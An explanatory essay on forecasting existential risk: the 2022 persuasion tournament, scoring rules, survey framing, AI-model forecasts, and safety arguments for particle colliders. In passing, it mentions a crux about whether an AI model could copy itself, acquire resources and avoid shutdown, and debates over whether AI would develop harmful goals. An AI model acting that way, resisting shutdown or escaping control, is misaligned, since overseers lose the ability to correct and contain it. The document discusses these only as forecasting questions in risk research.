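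None of this matters if the company would make the same decision anywhere in the range. If it would release the system at 1 in 10 million but withhold it at 1 in 300,000, the decision depends on the five guesses, and the company should say who made them and how accurate those people's earlier guesses were.

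## Asking forecasters and checking whether to trust them

When an estimate has to rest on guesses, an organisation can at least collect them carefully. In a forecasting panel, as in the Delphi study of AI risks, members usually start by answering privately, then exchange reasons and revise their answers. The organisers report the median answer and, once they know the outcome, score every member.

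Nobody can take that last step for human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, described forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the needs of people who worry about such risks, because feedback comes slowly. Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute still held one that year, after changing how they rewarded participants.

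### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biology. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that his team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

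Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally they showed each team what the other teams had concluded. Participants had to explain their numbers throughout, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash.

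| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts in the two AI rows are the AI specialists. Their higher estimates don't simply reflect a general tendency to give high numbers, because experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about natural extinction, where both could consult a long geological record. The AI experts' estimates also varied widely around the medians. A quarter of them put extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate.

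The 3% is the median of 29 volunteers who were willing to spend four months on the subject, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the view of AI researchers in general. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long ranked AI among the greatest threats to humanity.

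Four months of discussion changed few minds. In their first private forecasts, the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Even that modest change may be partly due to dropout, because about half the experts left before the end.

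Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. In one, an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and the argument got no further. A participant later recalled teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" who often took more than a week to reply. People arguing under those conditions may fail to persuade each other for reasons unrelated to AI.

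Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be shown to be wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding could also occur without this bias, because someone who expects AI progress to accelerate sharply will agree with the sceptics about the next two years, when progress is still slow, but disagree about 2100.

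### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

For questions due by 2030, the organisers set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters. A payment in 2100 would motivate nobody, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions with later dates. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would forecast, and the organisers rewarded the closest predictions. If the others are trying to find the right answer, the best way to predict their forecasts should be to look for the right answer too.

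Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on short-run questions with answers they could check. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group.

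That result depends on there being enough evidence to study. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is so little evidence about extinction that extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. They also expect future participants to copy the medians the institute has already published, since those are now the obvious guess at what other people will say. The estimates could then converge even if nobody had learned more about the risk.

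The people in the tournament who best predicted others' answers were also the least worried. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the fifth of AI experts who did best at these predictions put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but they did so by predicting other superforecasters well, and they were no better at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well just because they know each other's views.

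### Why two camps disagreed about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a much smaller group. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is, but it can help explain why people hold them.

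Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The researchers had hoped to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%, still far below 20%. If it didn't happen, they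 would hardly change their estimate, since they had expected that result. The researchers calculated that one of their strongest cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work (the sceptics said 90%, the concerned group 88%). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A question that ends in 2100 therefore covers very little of what the sceptics fear, though it covers most of what the concerned group fears.

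The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments, which some readers took as a sign of weak judgement. One reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects the past to continue can point to it. That seems to explain why the arguments are long, but each additional step still adds another chance of error.

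### Scoring the forecasts that came due

Forecasters can at least compare their records on questions that have been resolved. A scoring rule grades a forecast using the probability given and the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happened gets minus infinity, the worst possible score.

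Both rules reward honesty. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 0%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

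Together, the four questions probably favour the experts by about 3 to 1, roughly as much as a single question would. All four measured the same surge in language models, so someone who missed it on one question was likely to miss it on the others. Multiplying the experts' advantage across the four questions would give about 65 to 1, but that would be sound only if the questions were unrelated.

Forecasters made the opposite error on green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. By 2024, machines were removing 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, but it stayed at $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect quick change in their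 own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in each group did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual, which is a good reason to ask a panel instead of one person. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he expected muddled results, and they were muddled on the most important question, because people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any of the catastrophes were.

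More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He was more optimistic than most, and expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could reliably do tasks that take a person three hours, and models reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the typical respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

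By Todd's reckoning, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and many of them concern benchmarks and revenue, which tend to rise together, so here too there are fewer independent misses than there seem to be. Most forecasters were right that AI would have had little visible effect on employment or national income by now.

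### From faster progress to catastrophe

People who underestimated AI might seem to have underestimated the danger as well, and to some extent they probably did. How much depends on where their low estimate came from. Roughly,

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI).

In 2023, the sceptics already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. If recent progress made them certain of it, their 0.12% risk estimate would rise to 0.13%.

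The date when advanced AI arrives makes more difference. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So, by the group's own answers, a superforecaster who had become fully convinced over the last two years that such AI would exist by 2070 should have raised their estimate more than fourfold. The superforecasters' raised median was still only half the experts' initial one.

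The rest of the disagreement concerns what happens once such AI exists. Tournament teams argued about whether it would develop harmful goals, whether anybody would put it in charge of critical systems, and whether it would hunt down the millions of people in remote places. A score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about any of these. Fast progress leaves less time to prepare, and a more capable system could presumably find more ways to do harm, though it could also help with safety research. Forecasters who were wrong about the speed of progress have good reason to raise their risk estimates and to hold them with less confidence.

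### Catching someone who overestimates rare events

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1% and another at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could help anyone choose between them, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better score with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, and conclude that the exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

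F and G differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage per question is about

ε²/4 = 0.000025 with the logarithmic score, and
ε³/3 = 0.0000003 with the Brier score.

Luck changes the score on a single question by about 0.3. Averaging over N questions shrinks the effect of luck to about 0.3/√N, so it would take roughly 140 million questions to bring it below 0.000025.

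The calculation is correct for the case described, in which F and G answer different questions. F might get many questions with surprising outcomes while G gets easy ones, and it takes a vast number of questions for such luck to even out. Giving both forecasters the same questions reduces this problem. If both say 60% about the same election, they gain or lose the same amount, so luck affects the comparison only on questions where they disagree.

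Suppose F and G answer 1,000 questions on which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. G says 1% every time, while F's answers average 0.5%. About five of the events will happen. Under the logarithmic score, F beats G by about 0.005 points on each of the other 995, or roughly 5 points in total. On the five that happen, G gave the higher probability and regains about half a point each, or 2.5 in total. F should therefore finish about 2.5 points ahead. Luck typically shifts that lead by about 1.6 points, so F would score higher more than nine times in ten.

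In the original set-up only one question in a hundred is this rare, so the total is about a hundred times larger. The number of questions needed for 95% confidence is roughly

N = 2.7 × (variance of the difference in scores) / (average difference)².

With the logarithmic score, the variance and the average difference both come to about ε²/4. Therefore N is about 10.8/ε², or 108,000.

| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Of those, on events below 1% |
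|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100,000,000 | about 110,000 | about 1,100 |
| Brier | about 1,000,000,000,000 | about 80,000 | about 800 |

An organiser who wanted to test this skill would ask only about rare events. A thousand such questions would be a lot of work for a human panel, but not an unreasonable amount.

Larger exaggerations show up sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. This is the same 3/n rule that applies to accident-free records. Underestimation is even easier to catch, because a forecaster who gives one-in-a-million odds to 1-in-100 events will soon see one happen.

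Checking forecasters gets harder as the probabilities fall. To catch a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, an examiner would need about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that. The questions would also have to be unrelated, since a thousand forecasts about the same stock market crash provide little more evidence than one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection still stands. Even if a forecaster did well on a thousand lottery draws, earthquakes and surprise resignations, nobody would know whether that skill with small probabilities carried over to extinction by AI, which has no base rate. Karger hopes to approach the problem gradually. A forecaster can look up how many people lightning kills each year, but estimating the same risk fifty years from now takes some judgement about how technology will change. Researchers could see how quickly accuracy declines as the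 records become less relevant. That would be useful, but they would still have to take it on faith that the results applied to an event without precedent.

### Percentages, odds and a misread question

The wording of a question can change an answer far more than argument did in the tournament. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median for all causes fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, although the researchers had given people no new information about AI.

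titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, puts this down to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Percentages in daily life mostly run from 1 to 99, while "1 in X" makes people think of lotteries. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, also describes a kind of false modesty. Asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years, an imaginary friend called Ed admits he knows nothing about volcanoes, decides it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

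The lower answers aren't necessarily better. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave natural causes alone a 0.004% chance, or 1 in 25,000, of ending humanity by 2100. The graduates' estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes is 600 times lower, even though it also includes nuclear war and AI. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and used whatever low number was available.

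Giving people the probability of a comparable event can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. As of 2024 the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities and would probably shift less. But the shift already seen was a factor of 600,000, so even a much smaller one could matter.

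Survey answers can also be misreported. The institute's expert panel, LEAP, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its members and asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The first version of the report presented this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

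*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* argued that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and titotal later made the same argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. An expert who felt sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, while expecting most of the panel to choose something slower. An expert who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer, but would think there is a real chance of an unmistakable upheaval.

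The institute corrected the wording after the criticism. The difference matters because combining the panel's separate catastrophe figures for slow and rapid progress requires a probability for each speed, which the 23% figure doesn't provide.

### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models for forecasts instead of people. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses four of the most capable models available. Each one searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute says the exercise runs every week, so the forecasts can follow the news.

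The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the first results. The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For the median to be 6%, the other two models must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the four were fairly close together. The human experts on LEAP had given 2% for a similar question a few months earlier.

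The case for taking the models seriously is that one matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. Models could also answer the thousand questions about rare events that would exhaust a human panel. Their answers would show whether they exaggerate small probabilities, and the test would be cheap compared with paying people.

But ForecastBench has to use questions with answers that somebody can check, so a good score on it, like a good human track record, leaves doubt about whether a forecaster can predict extinction. The four models' forecasts also aren't fully independent. The models learned from much of the same text, and a model that searches the web for the risk of AI catastrophe can easily find the institute's own surveys, so three similar answers may all be based on the same few web pages.

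### When a forecast depends on an "if"

AIRO also asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than they forecast. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have six months later on an index of general ability. It then estimates the risk assuming that the score reaches the top quarter of its forecast range. This assumption raised the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

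Human experts have made larger adjustments of this kind. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

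Figures like these describe what people would expect after learning that something had happened, which may differ from what would follow if a government made it happen. For example, faster progress might go along with a bitter race between companies, and a law that slowed progress might not end the race.

Mistaking correlation for causation can make a law that reduces risk look as if it increases it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will prove hard to control. If it does, governments are 80% likely to pass a strict safety law, and if it doesn't, they are 10% likely to. The law halves the risk of catastrophe, from 20% to 10% if AI is hard to control and from 0.2% to 0.1% if it is easy. A perfectly accurate forecaster would then put the chance of catastrophe at 4.8% if the law passes and 0.7% if it doesn't. A minister who compared the two forecasts would think the law made catastrophe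 seven times as likely, but the first is higher mainly because governments are more likely to pass the law if AI is hard to control.

The institute has published preliminary forecasts for different policies. Anyone using them should check the models' assumptions about why a policy came into force. One remedy is to ask what the risk would be if legislators had decided by coin toss. In the example, the forecaster would then give 1.1% with the law and 2.2% without it, which is the comparison the minister needs.

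A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought the problem went deeper for AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a future without any effort to cut emissions. The reader argued that AI has no such starting point, because companies work on making their systems controllable simply in order to sell them. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, because officials rarely have to choose between a policy and a world in which nobody tries to control AI. They could ask forecasters to compare a rule that requires outside safety tests with one that leaves the testing to the companies, and both are easy enough to describe.

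## Allowing for errors in the risk calculation itself

Engineers and physicists sometimes calculate a risk far smaller than any forecaster would give, such as one in a billion. But the theory, model or arithmetic behind the calculation could be wrong. When the estimate is tiny, this possibility, called model error, can matter more than the estimate itself.

### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

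Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for it. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates the risk gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report's figure is 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

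P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would barely move. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible only sets the first term to zero.

Allowing for a flaw in the argument can raise or lower a risk estimate, depending on how high the estimate was to begin with. An estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower, so almost any value of P(X|not A) raises it. An estimate of 10% could move either way, usually by a small amount. An estimate close to 100% goes down. For example, Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of doom from AI leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance of survival. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is flawed, and an even chance of survival if it is, humanity's overall chance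 of survival is about 0.5%, or fifty times higher.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions to get a rough value for P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. People also make mistakes in simple calculations. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that a mistake could kill.

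In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on the conference or journal. The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes, large and small, and agreed that 263 were real. In a separate test, the system missed four in ten errors the researchers had planted.

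None of these rates is P(not A) for a catastrophe report. One of the "substantive" mistakes was a dataset size overstated a hundredfold, which might mislead readers without changing the paper's conclusion. People also read a catastrophe report more carefully than the average conference paper. Still, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems low for a report that rests on one long argument.

Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation, model and theory, because different checks catch them. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, and a second person redoing the sums might have noticed. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted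 4 to 8 million, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about a hundred times older, and rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error, which arose partly because nobody then knew that radioactive decay keeps the Earth warm.

### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

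Physicists have published detailed arguments that particle colliders are safe, and other physicists have looked for flaws in them. The first long dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, when the collider was about to start, a letter in *Scientific American* raised the possibility that it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also mentioned another hypothetical object, the strangelet, and called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his reply seems to have started the fear of strangelets.

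Wilczek then joined Jaffe, Busza and another colleague to review the dangers. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered three. In one, a black hole might swallow the surrounding matter and grow. In another, empty space might be only temporarily stable, like water that has cooled below freezing without turning to ice. A violent enough collision could then set off a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

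The third danger was the strangelet, a lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb one nucleus after another until the Earth became a ball about 200 metres across. This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, their stable form were negatively charged, and the collider could make one. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely.

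### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

The theory behind those judgements might be wrong, so the physicists also looked for similar collisions that had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are heavy nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei from cosmic rays have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 2 × 10²² times with at least RHIC's energy. The Moon has survived these collisions, which far outnumber the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC would make in ten years.

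When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, it strikes a nucleus that is standing still, so any strangelet produced would fly on at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could stop. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The Moon's survival might therefore show only that fast strangelets break up.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would later explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often strangelets can form. The calculation gave an upper limit on the risk of about 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran. This argument also has a gap, because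 a strangelet might last long enough to do damage at RHIC but decay before it reached a star.

### What the ceilings allowed

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) criticized the claim that the astronomical evidence was reassuring by itself. He did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets. Dar and colleagues had written that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At a risk of 2 in a billion a year, running it that long would produce one deadly strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

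The first version of the Brookhaven review had a similar problem. It described a ceiling of about 1 in 10,000 for RHIC's ten-year run as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that this description came from a calculation about the Moon. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, which could not have survived. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certainty, but at a 1-in-10,000 risk cosmic rays would have made only about one there on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

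Kent multiplied the upper bounds on the risk by the six billion people then alive. The bound based on exploding stars allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and the weakest bound in the revised Brookhaven review allowed 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. But if an upper bound is the only reassurance available, the experiment has to be acceptable even if the risk is that high.

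The reviewers withdrew the remark about a comfortable margin and said that their case rested on theory. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the new version. Kent's published paper had mistakenly doubled one of the ceilings, which he corrected in 2015 after a reader queried it.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on surviving

People who rely on the cosmic-ray argument may also just have been lucky, like the historians on the inhabited planets. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that even if a collapse of empty space sterilised the average region every 10,000 years, people in a lucky region would still see an intact universe.

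For black holes and strangelets, they looked at other planets and stars, whose destruction people could see and survive. None of the other planets has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. A collapse of empty space is harder to rule out because it would arrive at the speed of light, with no warning, so they used the date when the Earth formed. If such collapses were common, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions were sterilised more than once every 1.1 billion years on average, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late.

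They rounded this to one catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature would cause such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, so they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date is evidence only about disasters that can spoil a region before its planets form. It is not evidence about asteroid strikes, which can't destroy a planet before it exists. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for the collapse of empty space. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, because under the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions it was only ten, which would raise the ceiling to 1 in 10 billion. RHIC had been running for five years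 by then, and its safety case had not addressed the survival problem.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next machine was the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that by the time the LHC was ready, advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind part of the earlier case, Wilczek's view that colliders couldn't make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at tiny distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

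Physicists expected such black holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which nobody has yet detected directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if they didn't. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, but the difference in speed mattered here too. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged ones are harmless, but a neutral one would pass straight through.

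White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of stars, are dense enough to stop neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano found that the danger depended on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is less than about 20 billionths of a metre, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth came to harm. If it is more than about 1.5 billionths of a metre, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed white dwarfs known to be over a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so every distance falls into at least one. Neutron stars provided a further check.

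Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, objected that a black hole with different properties could give off dangerous radiation on Earth without leaving a trace in stars. He accepted Giddings and Mangano's technical results but not their starting assumptions, so he was alleging what Ord and colleagues call an error in the model. Giddings and Mangano published a critical reply. The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without harming the Earth.

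### How a second argument helps

Additional arguments for safety help because a disaster then requires all of them to be wrong. Suppose three arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, the second term of the formula falls to 1 in a billion.

Now suppose all three use the same measurement of cosmic rays, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being badly wrong. They would then have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing together, and the second term would be 1 in a million again. Kent warned of this problem in the case of RHIC, where the upper limits on risk based on astronomical evidence relied on some of the theory they were supposed to back up.

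The LHC arguments depend less on each other. The evaporation argument comes from quantum theory, while the white dwarf argument uses well-tested physics at larger distances and the observed ages of stars. There was more overlap among the people involved. Mangano co-wrote both the black-hole paper and the CERN safety review, and four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

### The number nobody can measure

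The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). There is no record of what happens when arguments that the world will not end turn out to be wrong, so a critic of an experiment could choose almost any value, including one high enough to make the experiment look dangerous. In the first example, values from one in a million to one in two would give a total risk from 1 in 500 million to 1 in 2,000.

Ord and colleagues admitted that they had little idea what P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, should be for the LHC. They instead calculated how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument.

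They understated the available argument. A flaw in a safety report doesn't make the disaster happen. Jaffe and colleagues had pointed out that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray evidence would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. All four conditions would still have to hold. If each had an independent 1-in-10 chance, the combined probability would be 1 in 10,000, well under 0.15%. The 1-in-10 figures are guesses, but physicists can debate each one separately.

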